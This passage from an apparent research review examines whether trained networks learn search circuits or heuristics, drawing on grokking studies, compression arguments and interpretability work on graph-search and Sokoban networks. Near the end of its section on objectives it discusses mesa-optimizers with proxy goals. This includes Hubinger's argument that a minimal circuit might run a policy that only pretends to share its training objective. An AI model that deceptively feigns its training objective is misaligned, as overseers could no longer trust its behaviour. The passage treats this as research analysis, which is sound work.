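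The shared layer also explains why copying appeared at all. On data that only copying could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the finished second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid. Even a second layer from a network trained only on data for the hybrid helped, if they took it after that network had seen between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Circuits with several stages start slowly, so a competing circuit that supplies one stage can speed them up.

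A fully formed hybrid, on the other hand, prevented copying from ever developing, even on data that allowed both. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition *strategy coopetition*, and they reproduced it with a simple loss:

loss = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α × *K*

*E*₁ is the error of copying and *E*₂ is the error of the hybrid. Each strategy is a product of three parts, two of which are shared. *K* is a penalty that grows when the unshared parts of both strategies are active, and α sets its strength. If μ is zero, either strategy can reduce the first term of the loss to zero, and the model ends up using whichever it learns faster. If μ is positive, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μ × *E*₂, so the hybrid keeps growing and the penalty eventually removes copying.

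According to the model, copying would last if it were as accurate as the hybrid. In the original data, the matching picture was usually a different drawing of the same character, which may have made it harder to recognize. When the researchers used the same drawing twice, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. Even a small, lasting difference in loss may therefore be enough to reverse an early lead.

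### Rules built on top of heuristics

In the parity networks that Merrill and colleagues studied, a few neurons took over and the rest became unnecessary. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) looked for the same pattern in BERT, an older language model, and found nearly the opposite.

Researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to say yes when the sentences share many words, but "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor". BERT did well on ordinary examples early in training and learned to handle examples where the shortcut fails much later, a delay that resembles grokking.

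Repeated pruning removed parts of the trained model while preserving its outputs as closely as possible. Subnetworks with half of the parts removed did almost equally well on ordinary examples but differed greatly on misleading ones, with accuracy on one type ranging from 4.1% to 50.2%. All of these subnetworks contained the same nine attention heads, which were already present just before BERT began to generalize, and handling the misleading examples took more parts. If separate circuits had been competing, the subnetworks that generalized should have used different parts from those that relied on shortcuts.

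Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, as the shortcut would require. Yet removing three of the nine reduced accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 3.6%, and on ordinary examples only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The heads that learned to recognize the swaps apparently use the output of the earlier heads, so removing the shortcut also disables the correction.

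Two tasks can use different features within the same attention head, so a shared head is weaker evidence than a shared computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that six tasks all used in Llama-3.2-3B, but circuits made of individual neurons overlapped much less. The removal experiment on BERT is more convincing than the overlap because it shows that the later ability depends on the earlier heads. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but caution that much larger models may generalize differently.

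### Memorized facts inside the general circuit

The general circuit for answering questions that combine facts needs the stored facts, whereas a network that has learned modular addition no longer needs its stored answers. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 made-up facts and on questions that combine two of them. For example, a question might ask when Barack's wife was born, which requires finding Michelle first and then her date of birth. The researchers left 5% of the facts out of the combined questions used in training and used those facts for testing.

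The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the linking entity, Michelle in the example, began to appear in its middle layers on the test questions. The network took about a million steps to answer those questions reliably. Another network, trained with added combined questions that used the held-out facts in both positions, learned the same reasoning path within 300,000 steps, without the long delay.

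He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the path forms early and that grokking gradually connects more of the memorized facts to it. If so, grokking does not add a second way of reasoning. They identified the path by decoding the middle layers. This shows that the linking entity is represented there, but it is weaker evidence that the answer depends on that entity.

They also trained a network on extra questions that used the held-out facts only in the second position. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, although the linking entity did not appear in its middle layers. A late jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a particular circuit has taken over. Even the network with the full path could use new facts only in the first step of a question, not the second. These results apply to transformers that reuse the same layers, since ordinary ones struggle with such questions even after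 long training.

### What keeps a circuit in use

According to the growth formula from the simple model, two circuits can coexist when each works on some examples where the other doesn't. Suppose each gives the right output, 1, on 80% of the examples and outputs 0 on the rest. Both work on 60% of the examples, and each works alone on another 20%. Under squared loss without weight decay, both end at a strength of 0.57, whichever had the early lead. When two circuits worked on every example, an early lead could leave one with 98% of the strength.

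A weaker circuit can persist alongside a stronger one if it alone gets some examples right, because those examples keep giving it gradient. They may form a separate group, like the wrong labels in modular addition, or they may be the mistakes of a circuit that is usually better, like the middle clauses of a long list. Weight decay can still remove the weaker circuit if those examples are too few to offset the penalty on its weights.

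Components that circuits share can also outlast the strategy that first used them. The copying strategy faded, but its second layer stayed in use. BERT's shortcut heads survived because the heads that corrected the shortcut depended on their output.

None of these experiments identified a circuit that performs search, but the same conditions would apply to such a circuit. Heuristics would keep some control if they handled situations that the search got wrong, and their parts would survive if the search used them to propose or evaluate options.

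## Whether a search circuit would be cheaper than a set of heuristics

The prediction that a search circuit would keep gaining control comes from an essay modelled on the grokking experiments, and it rests on a comparison of costs. In the essay's hypothetical network, which has memorized what to do in every situation, training can hand some of the situations over to the search circuit if

cost of storing their actions > cost of the circuit + cost of describing the situations.

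"Cheaper" here means less complex, and the essay assumes that training slightly penalizes complexity. The network has to encode the search circuit only once, so handing new situations over to it later reduces total complexity as long as this removes more complexity than describing those situations adds.

The essay's main illustration is a network that predicts the night sky. It first memorizes the planets' paths, then replaces those with epicycles (circles moving on circles), and finally with Kepler's laws, storing less each time. But neither epicycles nor Kepler's laws involve comparing candidates, so the illustration supports the claim that rules in general reduce storage more than the claim that search does.

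The commenter who doubted that grokking provides a mechanism for this drew a weaker conclusion from the experiments. Networks often have simple, general solutions that work only when many components work together, and weight decay, dropout and the training algorithm itself tend to favour these solutions once there is enough data. Search may or may not be the simple solution. A similar transition to search would also require a memorized policy for search to replace. A language model may have memorized much less than a network that groks, because it sees most of its training text only a few times, while the other network sees the same small table thousands of times.

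### The compression argument

The handover argument builds on one that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. Describing a route through a long maze requires listing every turn, whereas a procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a general maze solver from a single maze. How much search shortens the description depends on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and random noise has no structure for a search to use.

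Their second argument concerns variety. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training supplies *P* bits in total. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits whenever it runs, and divides the rest among *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Each situation therefore gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* bits.

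The best *x* is the point where one more bit of search would cost training *N* bits, since training could otherwise use those *N* bits to give every situation one more. To see how strongly variety matters, suppose that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*² (both are invented):

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from training | Bits from search | Search's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
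| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hubinger and colleagues note that a network's limited computing power caps *x*. If *x* were capped at 20 bits, search's share at 200 kinds of situation would be 29% instead of 100%. The model also assumes that a heuristic for one kind of situation is useless in every other, which probably makes heuristics look worse than they are.

The 2019 paper was more cautious than the essay that drew on it. Developers typically use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, and in that case Hubinger and colleagues expected training to do most of the optimizing and leave behind a network of tuned heuristics. They also guessed that penalizing description length would favour search and that penalizing computing time would discourage it.

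### Search uses up a fixed budget

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* accepts that the shortest program for a task often involves search, but disputes that gradient descent selects for short programs. A program's length doesn't indicate how long it takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but it is uselessly slow.

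Vendrov describes deep learning as finding the best way to use a fixed budget of perhaps 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If evaluating one move ahead takes ten steps, a network with this budget can look at most five moves ahead. It can evaluate candidates in parallel, but with 100 candidates, each gets only a million operations per step. A policy that chooses an action without searching could use the whole budget to judge the current situation.

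The essay on grokking assumes the opposite. Its author suspects that the first optimizer would get far more out of the same computing resources than the heuristics around it, much as humans advanced quickly once they could build on accumulated knowledge. Vendrov attributes human success mostly to language and imitation, which let people share knowledge, and doubts that individual humans are especially good at search. Human history is weak evidence for either view, because people can think about a problem for as long as they like.

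Vendrov allows for some exceptions. In domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomized mazes, search may need no more resources than heuristics, and a bias toward simplicity could then favour search. Gradient descent might also produce a process that steers without searching, like a thermostat. Evolution has to specify a brain with a comparatively small amount of DNA, which creates a pressure toward short descriptions that ordinary training lacks. Future training methods could create a similar bottleneck, for example if many separate computers trained one model over slow connections.

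The fixed limit on computation applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out intermediate steps runs another pass for every word, so it can use much more computation on a hard problem and could carry out a long search with the same weights at every step. That weakens Vendrov's objection for models that reason in text, but the search would be spread over many passes, and the circuit inside each pass might only generate or evaluate one step.

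### Small weights and short programs

Vendrov also claims that weight decay favours small weights, which is different from favouring short programs. Wentworth had argued that a program that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of the possible parameter settings and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that one could then shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought that a factor of two already meant a lot of freedom, and suspected that small norms and short descriptions were nearly equivalent. Vendrov said that such an equivalence would be a crux.

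In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved an equivalence of this kind for one class of networks. These networks apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of some smallest unit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. As *K* grows, the smallest weight penalty for a network that computes the function approaches *K*/log₂*K* units. Each nonzero weight adds at least one unit to the penalty, and recording its position in the network takes about log₂*K* bits. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the smallest penalty would therefore be roughly 50,000 units.

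So with small enough weights, such a network is also close to the shortest program. But it can repeat its layer as long as needed, which gives search the unlimited computing time that Vendrov says it won't have. Musat also cites a result by Jacot (2025) that relates the smallest norm of ResNets, which usually have a fixed number of layers, to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the function. A binary circuit has no loops, so a procedure that repeats a step 100 times must include it 100 times. If Jacot's result is the better guide to ordinary networks, small norms favour functions that take little computation, and search loses much of its advantage.

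Musat's equivalence also holds only for the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find, or may move away from. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from small recurrent networks that already solved language tasks perfectly, such as producing some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. When they continued training with gradient descent, the networks moved away from the perfect solution on all three tasks they tried, with or without weight decay. With weight decay, test loss ended 0.3% to 4.4% above the theoretical minimum, and the approximate description length of the weights rose at least twentyfold.

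The rise in description length overstates how much the networks changed. The researchers' code gives short descriptions to simple fractions, so changing a weight from 1 to 0.98734 makes the description much longer even if the network behaves almost the same. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that ordinary weight decay doesn't protect short, exact programs. When the researchers penalized description length directly, the networks mostly kept their solutions or reached shorter ones, but this required an evolutionary algorithm because gradient descent can't use that penalty.

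### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Wentworth replied to Vendrov that search can be much more efficient than enumerating and scoring plans. A general-purpose search can produce its own heuristics by *relaxing* a problem, which means ignoring most of its constraints. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest way through would be a straight line. The search can therefore use the straight-line distance to the exit to help choose which corridor to explore first, so it evaluates far fewer routes.

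The heuristics that guide a search tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar does well to start by finding a free slot, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the shops. One set of heuristics can therefore serve many goals, as long as the search accepts different goals as input. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. Wentworth argued that training would favour one reusable search over many specialized ones because it takes less space. A commenter added that agents in the real world keep meeting situations they could not have memorized, so they are under direct pressure to solve new problems.

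Vendrov called this a strong argument and became much more inclined to expect learned algorithms like A\*, despite the compute they require. But Vendrov said the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same procedure again, and still rejected the compression argument.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of equations, calculates the answer without trying any candidates. Vendrov would not call it search, but thought that Wentworth's definition would include it. A commenter insisted that the part of the chess program AlphaZero that suggests moves performs search on its own. Vendrov expected that it doesn't, but they soon agreed that they were probably using different definitions. People who use Wentworth's broader definition can expect general-purpose search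 in trained networks and still agree with Vendrov that the networks compare few candidates.

Even with a shared definition, researchers would still disagree about whether training favours short programs and how much computation a useful search needs within a single forward pass. The second question is hard to settle by argument because, as *Searching for Search* points out, there seem to be many more kinds of search algorithm than the usual examples suggest. An estimate for A\* may be a poor guide to the computation needed by the most efficient search that a network could learn.

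### An illustration of the crossover

A simple calculation shows which costs matter most. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a network faces *n* types of situation and that a heuristic costs *c* = 10 units per type, in whatever terms training penalizes, such as the sum of squared weights. A search circuit costs a fixed *K* = 900 units (this *K* is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity), plus *k* = 1 unit per type for recognizing the situation and specifying what counts as a good outcome there. The two options cost the same when

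*cn* = *K* + *kn*, so *n* = *K*/(*c* − *k*) = 900/9 = 100 types.

With 50 types, heuristics cost 500 and search costs 950. With 200 types, heuristics cost 2,000 and search costs 1,100. Changing the assumptions moves the crossover:

| Assumption | Types needed before search is cheaper |
|---|---|
| As above | 100 |
| Search fails on 20% of types, which still need heuristics | 129 |
| Search fails on 50% of types | 225 |
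| Search fails on 90% of types | never |
| The network needs three copies of the search | 300 |
| Each heuristic covers five types | 900 |

The extra copies are needed because the layers of an ordinary transformer have separate weights, so a network that repeats a search step three times in one pass needs the machinery three times. If a problem takes more steps than the network has layers for, search can't solve it in one pass, however many types there are. The crossover also depends heavily on how many types each heuristic covers, and nobody knows in general how widely a learned heuristic applies.

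Frequent easy cases can also make heuristics a better option than search. Suppose there are 200 types, but 20 of them make up 95% of the examples, and each 1% of examples the network gets wrong adds 100 units of loss. Heuristics for the 20 common types add 200 units and ignoring the other 180 types adds 500, for a total of 700, compared with 1,100 for search. The network therefore does best without search, even though there are twice as many types as at the original crossover. Search becomes the better option only when the rare types make up more than 9% of the examples.

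Once a network has the search circuit, the handover argument applies to one type at a time. Search takes over each type that it handles correctly and whose heuristic takes more than 1 unit. If "go left at a red wall" takes only half a unit, that heuristic stays. Whether search's share is bounded therefore depends on how many heuristics take less than 1 unit.

The calculation compares finished circuits, but gradient descent has to build them gradually. A network with heuristics for 200 types would save 900 units by switching to search, but as Hubinger and colleagues noted, much of an optimizing algorithm may have to be present before it helps at all. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of the general problem. On an algorithmic task, the paper's training objective favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random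 weights failed to find it.

### Crossovers in trained networks

Researchers have measured similar crossovers between simpler kinds of solution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of bits needed to describe a model to the number needed to correct its predictions. The first number is fixed, while the second grows with the number of training examples. If one model takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, and another takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05, the second has the smaller total beyond 2,000 examples.

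They tested this on images of handwritten digits with an added colour and a small watermark. Colour was easy to use but unreliable, while the watermarks predicted the answer well but required the network to memorize many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks changed which features they relied on in the order the calculation predicted. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, except that the competing solutions here differ in accuracy. With plentiful data, a search circuit could therefore win even if it were more complex than the heuristics, provided it made fewer mistakes. More data would favour the heuristics if the search circuit were simpler but less accurate.

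Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied the number of types directly. In one of their three tasks, a transformer saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next one. Training used a fixed collection of urns. The network could memorize the collection and work out which urns best fitted the draws, or it could estimate the mix from the balls it had seen, which also works for new urns. The researchers predicted its choice from

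(a constant) × *N*^(1−α) × (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity),

where *N* is the amount of training and α is a number fitted to the results. A positive total favours memorizing. They estimated each method's complexity by compressing its code and data, then raised the estimate to a fitted power. With three fitted numbers, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions on all three tasks, including under conditions that the researchers hadn't used for fitting.

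Training on more urns favoured the general method, because memorizing a longer list takes more storage. But with a moderate number of urns, networks learned the general method first and later switched to memorizing, which is the reverse of grokking. Memorizing fitted the training urns slightly better, and with enough training this advantage outweighed its complexity. Wider networks also memorized more, as though complexity were penalized less in them. If search is simpler than heuristics but slightly less accurate, longer training or a larger network could likewise cause a switch back to heuristics. However, neither method in this experiment chooses among actions, and Wurgaft and colleagues compared outputs without looking for separate circuits inside the networks.

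### What training fixes about the objective

A search circuit needs some measure of which outcomes are better. Training affects this measure only through the behaviour the measure produces and the capacity needed to represent it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards an agent when the lamp is on. An agent whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to have the lamp on both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

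The training data contain a clue, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But the two agents get the same loss while they behave identically, so the clue can't separate them. Adding episodes with a broken button would separate them, but it wouldn't separate other objectives that still lead to the same actions.

The essay on grokking goes further and calls the optimizer's preferences outside the memorized policy arbitrary. That is too strong if training favors preferences that are simpler or need less computation. An agent that values button presses doesn't have to represent the connection between the button and the lamp, so it can be simpler and leave more computation for planning. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with pain. Disliking pain takes a child much less computation than working out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children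 twenty years later, which it would have to do if it cared only about passing on its genes. They also expect such objectives to develop early, because these objectives depend on fewer other parts of the network.

The pressures that make search efficient could therefore also favour a substitute for the intended objective. Limiting computation might make search less likely, but where search arose anyway, the limit would favour a substitute more strongly. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, an essay by Hubinger, considers the extreme case of choosing the smallest circuit that solves a task. If the fastest way to solve some tasks is to run a learning process, and that process sometimes produces a policy that only pretends to share the training objective, then the smallest circuit for some task will also behave deceptively. Vendrov replies that search is not the most efficient way to solve most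 modern tasks, so the condition usually fails.

Sometimes the right behaviour depends on a flaw in the search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist, and cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. If it learned the truth during training and stopped cleaning, the loss would rise and gradient descent would push against the change. If it learned the truth after training, it would stop cleaning.

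## What networks trained on planning tasks learned

On some tasks, a network can do well only by working several steps ahead, so a search circuit would clearly lower its loss. Researchers have trained networks on route-finding, box-pushing puzzles and chess, then looked inside them for such a circuit. Some networks had learned something close to one, while others had learned a shortcut, even where it left a large error.

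### A shortcut that leaves one hard token

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a simple route-finding task on graphs, which are sets of numbered nodes with connections between them. In each graph, several arms lead out from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The node numbers are random, so memorizing one graph doesn't help with the next.

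*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example of a graph with 49 nodes, in which 12 arms lead out from node 29. The goal is node 2, and the right answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

Language models usually learn by *teacher forcing*. At every position, the network sees the correct answer up to that point and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word in ordinary text and a node here. Most of the path is then easy:

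| Token to predict | Answer so far | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | – | Copy the start node |
| 12 | 29 | Work out which of the 12 arms ends at 2 |
| 6 | 29, 12 | Look up the connection from 12 |
| 59 | 29, 12, 6 | Look up the connection from 6 |
| 2 | 29, 12, 6, 59 | Copy the goal node |

Only the second token requires planning. A network that has learned only the shortcuts picks an arm at random, so it gets one path in 12 right. Its loss on the second token is ln 12, or about 2.5, and its average loss over the five tokens is about 0.5.

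Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a larger transformer pretrained on ordinary text, and a Mamba network, which has a different design. All three fitted the training graphs perfectly but did no better on new graphs than picking an arm at random. Some runs went through the training data 500 times in case the network would eventually grok, but it didn't. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with two arms of five nodes, where guessing is right half the time.

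To confirm that the networks relied on the shortcut, the researchers chose the first step for them by picking an arm at random. The networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The second token is hard to learn because the steps needed to predict it are useful only together. To predict 12, the network can start at the goal, 2, and work backwards to 59, then 6, then 12. Suppose it could learn any of ten simple operations for each of these three steps. Only one of the 1,000 combinations gives the right answer, and getting two of the three steps right is no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a token grows exponentially with the number of steps.

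Gradient starvation explains part of the failure. The training set was a fixed collection of up to 200,000 graphs, so the network could memorize the second token for each one, and then no error was left to push it toward tracing the arm. But starvation can't be the whole explanation, because the network still failed when Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, even on graphs with only nine nodes. With new graphs, the network couldn't memorize the second token, so the error on it remained. A large error is therefore not enough to build a circuit if no small change to the weights reduces it.

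### What makes the task learnable

The simplest solution is to have the network write the path backwards. Each node on an arm has only one connection leading back toward the start, so the network can find every token with a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even networks trained from scratch could do the task this way.

In another experiment, the networks were trained without seeing the earlier tokens of the correct answer, which made the shortcut impossible. In most cases the task became too hard for them to fit even the training graphs. On some of the easier graphs they did learn the task, and they learned the later tokens first, as if working back from the goal.

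Frydenlund found several other changes that help small transformers, including hiding only part of the answer, predicting several future tokens at once, and training on graphs of different sizes. One of the most informative was to choose a random node on the correct arm as the goal. If the goal is 12, the network can copy it. If the goal is 6, it has to go back one step, and if the goal is 59, two steps. Each problem adds one step to a problem the network can already solve, so learning each step immediately reduces the loss.

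This change leaves the shortcut in place, since the network is still given the correct answer up to that point. The shortcut therefore doesn't prevent the network from learning to trace the arm, as long as there is a gradual way to learn it. Frydenlund concludes that the change works because it breaks the task into smaller problems, and that the other successful changes do this too. But with the original fixed training set and a few other original settings, choosing a random goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. All of the methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the largest graphs had only a few arms.

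The task probably does not test search in the narrow sense, because a network that works back from the goal never has to compare options. In another experiment, Frydenlund had networks first write out, for every arm, which starting node belonged with which end node. They learned to list the nodes at one end of the arms in order, but not to match them with the nodes at the other end, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The difficult part was following a chain of connections, which a search circuit would need to do in addition to choosing between chains.

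### Search on graphs with the right training examples

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which paths can branch and merge. The network had to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured each graph's difficulty by its *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps a search must take to distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones.

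In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these graphs did poorly when the lookahead was larger, even at values that occurred in training, such as five. Another network trained on the same number of graphs, but with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, was almost perfect on every test. The researchers had also designed this second set of graphs so that simple heuristics wouldn't work. Frydenlund suggests that this training succeeded because it included problems of many lengths, so the network could learn the short ones first.

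Saparov and colleagues then reconstructed what the successful networks do. For each node, the network records which other nodes can be reached from it, or which can reach it. Each layer merges these records. In a chain of nodes from 1 to 5, for example, if node 1's record extends to node 3 and node 3's record extends to node 5, merging them shows that node 5 can be reached from node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight.

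This is fairly close to search in the narrow sense. The nodes next to the start are the candidates, and the network can choose one from which the goal is reachable. But it builds the records for all nodes at once instead of trying routes one after another. This partly answers Vendrov's objection that a network has too few sequential steps to look far ahead, because each additional layer doubles the distance it can cover.

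Heuristics seem to have retained little control over these networks' answers. Across 2,000 test graphs, merging explained nearly all of the answers from networks that had learned the task, and the same analysis didn't find merging in an untrained network. The researchers allow that other algorithms or heuristics may have been active on some graphs. The method also had limits, as a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

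With network size fixed, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. When the researchers instead varied network size on graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner but didn't consistently need less training to get from there to the solution. Networks still had trouble with large graphs when they could write out the steps of a search. All of these networks were small, and the researchers say that much larger ones might behave differently.

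#### Examples that strengthen the heuristic

Harder examples don't always favour the more general algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that must tell whether two nodes in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this task perfectly if no two connected nodes are more than 3^*L* steps apart. The limit is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three.

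Training graphs within the limit strengthened the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it strengthened a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact algorithm.

In the earlier two-circuit model, the examples that a heuristic got wrong allowed a late search circuit to grow. This happens only if the search circuit can solve those examples. If it can't, they strengthen whichever circuit guesses better, which may be the heuristic. Whether search takes over can therefore depend on how many of the training problems it can solve with the layers available to it.

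### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards without a built-in simulator of the game.

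The best network, DRC, has three layers and keeps a memory between moves. It runs the layers three times before every move, using the same weights each time, so it can repeat a planning step without another copy of the weights. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 92% for an ordinary image-processing network and 84% for the best network with built-in planning machinery.

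Repetition also seems to have helped the network generalize. When the researchers trained DRC on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a version with one layer that ran only once per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

The researchers also forced the network to stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra time would help a search, but it could also help a set of heuristics that gradually improves an answer. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and left open how the network produced that behaviour.

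#### Changing the plan changes the route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC network. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read particular information from a network's internal signals. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked.

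A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers tested whether these plans affect what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one. While the agent played, they added signals that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent or the box toward the long one. As a comparison, they added signals of similar strength from untrained probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

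| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the plan controls the agent's moves, at least in simple levels made for the test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the new direction 49% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level impossible to solve. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

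#### When planning appeared

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from extra computation, so the plans and the ability to use it developed together early in training.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed a similar network for longer and measured how many more levels it solved with eight idle steps than with none. Most of the increase came in the first 70 million training steps, and the benefit then grew slightly until about 200 million. After that it stayed constant on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers suspect the network developed better heuristics for when to think on medium levels.

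This is about as close as the Sokoban studies come to testing whether a planner's control keeps growing or levels off. The benefit of extra time levels off, as expected if the planner's share of control is bounded. But that benefit could also shrink because the network has learned to finish its plan in the time it normally has. Ablating the planning circuit in each saved copy of the network would measure the circuit's control more directly.

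The agent had also learned to make time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave it six idle steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

#### Does the planner search?

The 2024 study distinguished having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search in the narrow sense. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network doesn't search. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the amount of computation the network needed for a level didn't match the number of positions the A\* algorithm had to explore.

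A year later, the same group reported much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the group calls path channels, these numbers represent planned movements. For example, a high number in a "right" channel can mean that a box on that square will go right.

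The network starts routes at the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend them square by square from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can develop. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one. In a test level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other quickly, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions.

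This comes close enough to count as search under the narrow definition, because the network develops more than one route and selects between them. Its evaluation of the routes is less explicit, since the path channels don't record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take a longer one.

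Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. In their view, the numbers in the path channels act as a learned measure of value, which differs from the training reward because that reward includes a penalty for every step. The difference is harmless here. But Hubinger and colleagues required a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and in this network the same numbers represent both the route and the preference for it. The evidence that the network contains an optimizing circuit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has an explicitly represented objective.

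To see how much the network depends on its plans, the researchers erased what the path channels remembered from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Some of the non-path channels seem to support heuristics for choosing moves, but the experiment doesn't show what share of moves comes from heuristics, because the network could still work out short plans from the current board.

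The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four networks trained from other random starting weights. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network of a different type and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They caution that it is still unknown whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

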